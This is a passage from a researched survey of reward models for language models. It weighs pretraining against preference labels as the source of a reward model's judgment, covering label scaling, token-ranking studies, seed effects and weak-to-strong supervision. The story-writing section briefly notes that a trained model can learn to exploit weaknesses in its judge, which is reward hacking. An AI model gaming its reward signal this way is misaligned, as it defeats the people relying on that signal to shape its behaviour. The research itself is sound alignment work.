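| Source of the 800,000 pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
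| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| StackOverflow (programming) only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

A model trained only on votes on mathematics answers did about as well as one trained on votes from the whole site. It scored slightly lower on two benchmarks, higher on RM-Bench and level on the other two. RMB tests harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and votes on mathematics answers contain almost nothing about how to answer a dangerous request. The model's knowledge of such requests must have come from elsewhere, presumably pretraining.

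The natural explanation is that pretraining leaves the network with many ways of ranking two answers, such as by accuracy, relevance, politeness or length, and training on the votes selects the combination that best predicts them. If mathematics voters and programming voters reward roughly the same combination, training on either set of votes will find it, and the network can then apply it to subjects that the votes didn't cover. The Qwen team concludes that preferences are independent of subject matter.

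That conclusion is too broad, because voters on one site share its norms. StackExchange moderates strictly, and its users expect complete, relevant answers. A reward model trained on Reddit votes was a much worse judge than one trained on StackExchange votes, although both had the same starting model and the same number of pairs. Reddit users may vote for jokes and agreeable opinions, or their votes may simply be noisier. In another experiment, the team dropped every Quora pair on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised scores on all benchmarks, but the same filter did little for StackExchange. The difference suggests that noise explains part of the gap between the forums. The filtered data also reflected some of the existing model's judgment.

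On most benchmarks, the reward model did about as well when trained on pairs whose net votes differed by only one or two as when trained on pairs whose net votes differed by eleven or more. Many weak labels are enough if they only have to point the model towards a quality it already represents.

It is harder to say how many labels that takes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that only has to do selection. The system first learned a small set of basic scoring functions from many people's preferences, then described each new user by weights on those functions. Ten to twenty well-chosen comparisons were enough to fix a new user's weights. The basic functions came from preference labels, not directly from pretraining, but the result gives an idea of how few labels selection can need when the candidates are few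 and known.

The forum experiments used a million times as many comparisons, and the 72B model was still improving on the checkable questions. If the labels had only selected among a handful of qualities, the improvement would have stopped long before. Some of the later labels probably corrected the early shortcut about length, and others may have taught distinctions that the network couldn't make before. The mathematics run doesn't separate these effects, because the team used 800,000 pairs throughout and didn't report the 7B model's accuracy before training on votes. As a rough baseline, Garg and colleagues found that other small models score 60% to 78% on RewardBench without labels. The 83% from the mathematics votes is a real gain over those scores, though most of the improvement over chance was available without any votes.

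### Better knowledge or better prediction of raters

A bigger model may be more accurate because it knows more about which answers are right. It may also be better at guessing what a crowdworker will choose. Both would raise accuracy on new pairs labelled by the same crowdworkers, which is all that Anthropic's formula measures.

A test that Bai and colleagues ran on about 320 pairs is ambiguous in the same way. Their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who had supplied the labels. The model may have had better judgment than the crowdworkers, but averaging alone could also explain the result, because a model that predicts the typical crowdworker's choice avoids individual workers' mistakes.

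Tests with checkable answers help because they don't depend on any rater's opinion. In *WorldPM*, the Qwen team also reports such tests for ordinary reward models, trained without the forum stage on two public datasets, one with about 7,000 comparisons and one with about 800,000. These results allow a rough comparison of the effects of model size and number of labels. The scores are again pairwise accuracies in percent.

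| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 70.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Inserted factual errors (RM-Bench chat) | 51.9 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1 | 65.5 | 62.2 | 67.6 |

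On academic knowledge, the 72B model trained on 7,000 comparisons scored higher than the 7B model trained on 800,000. Having about ten times the parameters helped more than having over a hundred times the labels, as expected if the judgment depends on facts that a larger network has stored. The larger dataset also helped the larger model more, adding 8.5 points to its score compared with 4.4 for the 7B model.

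On the users' votes, by contrast, labels helped more than model size. More labels added 3.5 to 5.4 points, while a larger model added almost nothing with few labels and 2.1 points with many. Anthropic's formula, which also describes people's choices, likewise gives labels the larger coefficient. Surprisingly, model size made almost no difference on math, while the larger dataset added eight or nine points. The two datasets differ in content as well as number of labels, so the gain may come from the kind of comparisons in the larger one.

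The row on factual errors looks like the strongest evidence for pretrained knowledge. The 7B model was close to chance with 7,000 comparisons and reached only 57% with 800,000, while the 72B model reached 77% with 7,000. But after the Qwen team corrected for length and formatting, the 7B model scored 78.3% with 7,000 comparisons, close to the larger model's 81.0%. Perhaps the small model could already detect the errors, but its bias toward long answers hid this. In that case it had latent knowledge in the sense of the first section. Alternatively, the correction itself may have supplied some of the accuracy. The team fitted the correction's weights to the test labels, so if correct answers in this set tend to have a certain length or layout, the correction would pick that up even if the model had detected no errors.

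On a coding test, the correct answers from Claude 3 Haiku, one of the four models that supplied responses, were usually the shorter ones (a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness). A reward model that favored short code would have scored well on these answers without assessing whether the code was correct, so the team removed them.

Checkable answers don't by themselves distinguish the two explanations. StackExchange voters are often right about code and mathematics, so a network that predicts their votes well will also favor correct answers, and a larger network will do it better. As with the average-speed problem, the two explanations predict different results only where the raters are wrong. The sets of flawed responses come closer to testing such cases, because their builders wrote some of the responses specifically to mislead a judge, and the largest models did improve on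 them. However, none of these tests includes a record of which pairs would have fooled the StackExchange voters.

### Later results on size

Work since 2025 has produced mixed results. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that in two families of reward models that output a single number, InternLM2 and Skywork, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than those with 20 or 27 billion. Size did help its own reward models, which reason in writing before they give a verdict. These were trained from Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored higher after training and gained more from it. The paper also fits a straight line to the three gains and extends it to 72 billion parameters, but three points are weak evidence for that extrapolation.

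*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains reward models from different starting models on the same 26 million curated comparisons. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs for testing automated judges, the reward model built on Qwen3 0.6B scored 67.5%, the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 73.3%, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0%. Switching from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B raised the score more than a thirteenfold increase in size within Qwen3 did, so parameter count is evidently a rough measure of what a starting model contributes.

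The most regular trend comes from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), in which the reward models' validation loss fell as a power law in training compute ($R^2 = 0.991$). This loss is for the pretraining task of telling apart the outputs of different models, so the smooth curve is weak evidence that the scores follow correctness.

### Diminishing returns from labels

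In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for the number of labels. They measured how good an assistant's answers become when developers optimize them against the reward model, instead of how often the reward model agrees with the labels. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose every possible response has a true quality drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
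2. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels contain no information about the rest, so the best use of them is to choose a good response from those $2M$.
3. Only a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, which leaves about $2pM$ candidates.
4. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average.

The gain over an unoptimized assistant is therefore at most

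$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$$

This limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response suited every prompt ($p = 1$), 600 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would allow up to 5.2, a 37% increase from 500 times as many labels. A second limit depends on how far optimization may move the assistant from its starting point.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They used its labels on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models, built on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they took up to 8,192 responses, kept the one that the small model scored highest, and looked up the large model's score for it.

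For the 0.6B model, the gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with $R^2 = 0.992$. Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted far worse (0.803 and 0.571), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), and a statistical test did not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the larger models, the test favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fits were slightly looser. With either curve, each additional label adds less than the one before, as Anthropic's formula also implies for accuracy.

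The theory behind the law leaves out pretraining. In step 2, a label about one response gives no information about any other, whereas a pretrained network generalizes from the responses in its training pairs to similar ones. The experiment depends on this generalization, since none of the 128 test prompts appeared in training. The fraction $p$ loosely represents generalization, but the theory doesn't derive it from what the network learned in pretraining. The close fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

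### Accuracy on fixed pairs and usefulness in training

The experiments so far mostly score a reward model on pairs collected in advance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tested whether this accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains an assistant, using creative writing, where nobody can check an answer. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, which were used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

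The untrained 4-billion-parameter judge, when prompted to reason before answering, matched the reference judge's story preferences 60.0% of the time. Training it on labels with the most effective method raised this to 83.2%. On the tests of academic knowledge, by contrast, using a larger network helped more than using a hundred times as many labels. Taste in stories varies between communities, so a network can't learn the reference judge's taste from general text alone.

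Raychev and colleagues then used the small judges to train story-writing models. The writing model produced two stories, the judge picked one, and training moved the model towards the winner. Larger judges generally produced better writing models by the reference judge's ratings, even when the judge was larger than the writing model. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the better writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the writing model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 of a writing model trained by the same kind of judge without any labels. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the difference may not come from the reasoning.

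The fixed pairs contain stories written by people, but during training the judge evaluates stories from a model that changes in response to its judgments. A judge can therefore match the labels well and still have weaknesses that the model learns to exploit.

The benefit of size is also hard to interpret here, because the reference judge and all the smaller judges are Qwen3 models. A larger Qwen3 judge may rate stories more like the 32-billion-parameter one because it has better literary judgment, or because the two learned similar tendencies from similar pretraining.

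## Reward models trained on the same labels from different starting models

Another way to separate the two sources is to hold the labels fixed and change the starting model. If two reward models train on the same comparisons with the same settings but score answers differently, the difference must come from the starting models or from randomness in training, such as the initial weights of each new head.

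### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Pairwise accuracy can hide such differences, as the invented test set in the first section showed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked at the scores themselves. They gave each reward model one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary, with each token serving as a complete response. Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking of one-token answers. Ranking all longer answers this way is impractical, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

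They did this for ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Nine were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best-placed model with two billion parameters. Two of the ten came from one developer, who had trained them on the same preference data:

| Starting model | Among the highest-scoring answers | Among the lowest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
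| Gemma 2 2B | "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | Words for violence, slurs |
| Llama 3.2 3B | "freedom", "love", "life", "opportunity" | Mostly fragments of computer code |

Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". The team thinks this is because such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of preference datasets. If so, the labels caused the low scores with both starting models.

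The team then measured how similarly each pair of the ten models ranked the tokens, and what similar pairs had in common. Sharing a starting model family explained 27% of the variation in similarity by itself. But when the regression also included closeness on the leaderboard, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and shared family only 0.05. The sample can't really separate the two, because the three highest-ranked models were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so rank, size and family overlap.

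### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) measured the apparent contrast between "love" and "freedom" using two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends", "family"). The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the best thing in the world, in varying phrases, and half for the worst.

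On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. A tendency to score certain words higher whatever the question would not explain this reversal, because it would have produced the same ranking on both kinds of question. The 2025 study had found a tendency of this kind, in which many of the models gave higher scores to more common English words even after the researchers controlled for emotional tone.

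The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 in Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the higher-ranked group would be higher than a random rank from the other about 61% of the time. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The difference is clearer at the top of the rankings, which matters most because reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards the highest-scoring answers. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, but the gap was smaller, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

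A second dictionary, of 2,040 words about morality, gave more mixed results. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so these differences may have more to do with the words than with the values.

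Reward models rarely score one-word responses in practice, and their behavior on them may not carry over to paragraphs. However, the 2025 study also used an automated search method from research on jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety training) to find high-scoring responses of several tokens, and these showed broadly the same patterns.

### Tracing the difference to the starting models

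The ten public models differ in size, training data and method as well as in starting model, so Christian and colleagues tested language models before any reward training. They measured the log-probability that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as the next word after each question. On the positive questions, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern again reversed on the negative questions.

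The versions of both models that had only been pretrained showed the same pattern, so the split existed before Google and Meta trained the models on example answers or preferences.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a model against a reward $r$ while penalizing it for drifting from its starting point produces

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

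$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\beta$ sets how far the reward can move the model, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives a formula that works for almost any two models, whether or not one was trained from the other:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

This is the implicit reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and $1/\beta$ is a positive constant, so the ranking of answers to the same prompt depends only on the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

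The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Tokens that neither model would ever produce can have enormous ratios, because both probabilities are tiny. To correct for this, the team weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for the first model's probability and $q$ for the second's, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The following example uses invented probabilities, with Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second.

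| Answer | $p$ (Gemma) | $q$ (Llama) | $\log q - \log p$ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| A stray symbol | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The stray symbol distinguishes the two models most by raw ratio, but its weighted score is near zero. To check this score, the researchers tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

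With the real probabilities for the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model, even though larger models are more accurate judges on many tests.

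The log-probabilities come from the unembedding layer, which most reward models lack. A new head can therefore pick up whatever favors "freedom" in Llama only if it also exists in the hidden states. The matching patterns make that likely, but Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### Training on identical labels

The most controlled evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself, starting from the same small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. All runs used identical settings, with two passes over the data and the standard loss from the first section. The training data were Skywork, with about 77,000 pairs, and subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. The team saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary again each time.

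On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and stabilized without closing about a third of the way through training. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words like "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". By step 4,000 of 9,578, about 88% of token pairs in the Llama-based model and 93% in the Gemma-based model were already in their final order.

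Across the training runs, the source of the labels made little difference but their number did.

| Reward models compared | Pairs | Gap between them after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, though more pairs narrow it |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularization | Over 630,000 | Large |

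The figure of about 100,000 pairs therefore applies to one pair of starting models and one contrast in values. The team also trained reward models from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which favored communion even more strongly than Gemma did. On Skywork, the gap between it and the other models never narrowed and may have widened slightly.

The last row comes from a different kind of reward model, trained by another team. These models keep the original unembedding layer alongside the reward head, and a regularizer (an extra term in the loss) penalizes them for losing the ability to generate text. This should preserve more of the starting model, so the large gap may be due to the regularizer rather than to the limits of 630,000 labels. The two reward models in the "love" and "freedom" example above are also of this type, so that example is a poor guide to ordinary reward models.

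The team's training method may also have preserved some of the differences between the starting models. The team used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Training every parameter might have closed the gap with fewer labels.

The two main findings are in tension. The gap was narrower in runs with more labels, but within the Skywork run it stopped narrowing well before the model had seen every pair once. These curves follow one question and one model per condition, so some of their detail may be noise.

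The question about the greatest thing has no right answer, and ordinary preference pairs probably seldom cover it. The experiments measure how much a starting model contributes to a reward model's taste on such a question. The starting model could matter less for knowledge of chemistry, because labels that reward correct answers would push both reward models in the same direction.

### Different pretraining seeds

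Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, design and later tuning, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The seed determined the initial parameters and which part of the same web-text corpus the model saw. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, changing only the seed for reward-model training, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. None of the pretrained models had been instruction-tuned.

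On held-out pairs from the same source as the labels, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. To see whether they would choose the same answers, the team generated 16 responses to each prompt and checked how often two reward models picked the same one as best. Chance agreement is about 6%. These are the results for summaries of Reddit posts:

| Parameters | Accuracy on held-out pairs (with standard deviation) | Agreement on the best of 16, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
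|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, although they trained on the same labels and scored about the same on the usual test. The labels were evidently consistent with many different reward models, and the pretrained network influenced which one training produced. Results on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons were similar, with 54.7% and 43.6% agreement at the largest size.

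A reward model also overrated its own picks, and this too depended on pretraining. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than an unselected summary. Models that shared its pretraining scored the choice only 1.96 points higher, and models from other pretraining runs scored it 1.68 points higher. A developer who checks one reward model against another built from the same checkpoint will therefore get too favorable a result.

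During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues took five summaries per prompt from the assistant every 2,000 steps and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of reward models, which measures how similarly they order the summaries. The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting assistant was weak. It was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same seed.

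This kind of disagreement is arbitrary, so averaging reward models can reduce it. At the largest size, summaries chosen by averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the original assistant's 90.0% of the time, according to a larger reward model's scores. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and averaged 85.3% for single models. But averaging several Llama-based reward models wouldn't remove a tendency that all Llama models share.

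The five reward models also shared some tendencies. Assistants trained for helpfulness with three of the five models, or with the average of all five, came to write lists in about half of their answers. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and raters chose and rejected them about equally often. The habit may come from the pretraining text and network design that all five models shared, or raters may have preferred some related quality that the models then generalized too far.

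### Disagreement from chance alone

In the same table, reward models that differ only in their second-stage seed often disagree. At the largest size, two reward models trained from the same pretrained network picked different summaries 43% of the time.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that scores varied even among reward heads that read identical hidden states. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, starting from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, and attached nine more heads to it. Then they froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten heads on the same pairs. The heads' scores for the same response had a typical standard deviation of about two points. Raising one response's score by two points would change its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%. The gaps between better and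 worse responses also varied, so the heads didn't merely differ by a constant. However, the extra heads trained for only half a pass over the data at a low learning rate, and some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights.

A gap between two reward models thus doesn't necessarily reflect different pretraining. Christian and colleagues don't report how much two Llama-based reward models would differ if only the seed changed, which would be the natural baseline for their training runs. Their result still seems unlikely to be chance, because the same difference appears in two datasets, ten public models and the underlying language models.

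### How values last through training

Two studies tracked assistants' values during training and reached compatible conclusions using other methods. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical story, someone bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted, and the language model picks one of eight replies. From many such choices, the researchers estimated the relative weight the language model gives to giving accurate information, being kind, and appearing to be both.

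They trained two instruction-tuned starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on two feedback datasets with two training methods, giving eight combinations. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the method. Christian and colleagues note that their own curves are similar, with a gap that is also widest at first and narrows without closing.

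The comparison with the datasets is weaker than it looks. In half the runs, the assistant learned from the same existing reward model, ArmoRM, whichever dataset was used. Changing the dataset in those runs changed the prompts and example answers but not the source of the scores.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied training on example answers separately from the preference training that follows it. At many points during training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training on example answers changed these stances quickly. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training it on synthetic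 instructions left that probability about the same and raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.15.

The same base model acquired different stances from different example answers, which complicates the idea that values come from pretraining. Christian and colleagues found the split between agency and communion in models that had only been pretrained, so example answers can't have created it. But a reward model built on an instruction-tuned checkpoint probably starts with some values from pretraining and some from instruction tuning.

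Preference training moved the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic preference dataset, with three methods, and the stance probabilities on three topics mostly shifted by 0.2 or less. They call the changes minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets taking nearly the same stances, so that the labels contain little information about values. When they trained on a synthetic dataset in which the two responses clearly differed in stance, the models' values did change, by amounts that depended on the method.

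The same explanation could also explain why the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed so slowly. If few of the 106,000 pairs contrasted agency with communion, most of the labels did not bear directly on the gap, and a much smaller dataset built around that contrast might close it. Christian and colleagues trained only on general-purpose preference data, so their runs don't test this.

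## Strong models trained on a weak model's preference labels

If pretraining supplies most of a reward model's judgment, a strong model should need its labels for little more than identifying the task. Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2023 by training large language models on poor preference labels from a much smaller one and measuring how far the large models outperformed it. The small model stood in for human raters, who may eventually have to judge answers from AI systems more capable than themselves.

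### Three models and one ratio

The experiment needs a weak supervisor, a strong student and a strong ceiling. On preference data, it runs as follows:

1. The researchers split the human comparisons into two halves.
2. They train a small model on the raters' labels for the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
3. The weak supervisor scores both responses in each pair of the second half. The resulting probability that one response is better replaces the rater's label.
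4. They train a larger pretrained model on those probabilities. This is the strong student, and it never sees a rater's choice.
5. They train another copy of the larger model on the raters' labels. This is the strong ceiling.

The split keeps the raters' choices out of the student's labels, because a supervisor that labelled its own training pairs would partly repeat the labels it was trained on.

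If the supervisor gives one response a probability $q$ of being better and the student gives it $p$, the student's loss on the pair is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when $p=q$, so a student can outperform its supervisor only by failing to copy it exactly. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated part of the experiment, attributes the improvement to the pretrained student's prior, which favors the truth even though the labels fit the supervisor's crude rules better. Suppose the supervisor usually favors the correct answer to an arithmetic problem but makes mistakes when the numbers have more than three digits. If the student's hidden states already separate correct answers from incorrect ones, a modest amount of training will teach it to favor correct answers before it learns the supervisor's mistakes on longer numbers.

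The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor agrees with the raters on 65% of test pairs, the student on 67% and the ceiling on 75%, the PGR is (67 − 65)/(75 − 65) = 0.2, so the student has recovered a fifth of the gap. The PGR is 0 for a perfect copy of the supervisor, 1 for a student as good as the ceiling, negative for a student worse than its supervisor, and above 1 for a student that beats the ceiling. It is very sensitive when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the ceiling in this example were 66%, the same two-point gain would give a PGR of 2.

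### About a tenth of the gap

Burns and colleagues used base models with the same architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They began with plain fine-tuning, in which the strong student model trains on the weak model's labels with no added technique.

| Task | What the model predicts | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | The answer to two-way questions on commonsense, sentiment, ethics and other topics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
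| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which response the rater preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, including on preference data. But with a ten-point gap, as in the worked example, the typical student on preference data would have gained only one point.

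The difference in size between supervisor and student doesn't explain why students recovered so little of the performance gap on preference data. The share was low even when the two models were close in size, and passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate-sized models made no difference. On chess, by contrast, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, and the chain helped.

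These results come from 2023 models and a proprietary mixture of the datasets behind ChatGPT's reward models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. In the main comparison on preferences, the supervisor was at about GPT-2's level and the student at about GPT-3.5's. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They listed the difference between the results on language tasks and on preference data as an open question.

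### Replications with open models

The finding that a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor has replicated well on language tasks. EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On four others, all the models were almost perfect. None of EleutherAI's changes to the training helped consistently, so it suggested that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. EleutherAI didn't report a test on reward modelling.

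Results on preference data are less consistent. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a week of tuning four existing methods by hand produced a PGR of at most 0.23 on chat preferences. It also reported that most methods reached only about 0.2 across that task and two others, checking math and checking code.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran the reward-modelling experiment on six public preference datasets. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. The table shows the student's and the ceiling's gains over the supervisor, in points of pairwise accuracy. The paper reports the student's gain and the PGR, and the ceiling's gain is calculated by dividing the student's gain by the PGR.

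| Dataset | Llama student's gain | Llama ceiling's gain | Llama PGR | Qwen student's gain | Qwen ceiling's gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 5.31 | 32% | −3.06 | 3.49 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 3.17 | 99% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.37 | 73% | −0.41 | 0.46 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 2.52 | 123% | 1.48 | 0.92 | 161% |
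| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 3.36 | 146% | 0.82 | 0.08 | About 1,000% |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 1.85 | 56% | −0.51 | 2.67 | −19% |

The PGRs range from −89% to about 1,000%, mostly because some of the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are tiny. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling beat its supervisor by less than a tenth of a point, so almost any change in the student's accuracy would produce an extreme ratio. It is more informative to add up the points over the six datasets before dividing. The Llama students gained 15.6 points and their ceilings 18.6, a pooled PGR of 84%. The Qwen students lost 1.2 points while their ceilings gained 7.9, a pooled PGR of −16%.

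Neither figure is close to OpenAI's 10%, but OpenAI's students were base models, while the Llama and Qwen students were instruction-tuned and had probably already received preference training. Such a student may match the raters' taste because earlier raters taught it something similar, which would raise the PGR without showing that pretraining had supplied the judgment. The difference between the two model families suggests that the result also depends heavily on the starting model, as it did in the experiments on agency and communion.

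On two datasets, the Llama student clearly beat the same model trained on the raters' labels. This may be because the supervisor's labels average over many raters' choices and are therefore less noisy.

### What the student had and what the supervisor passed on

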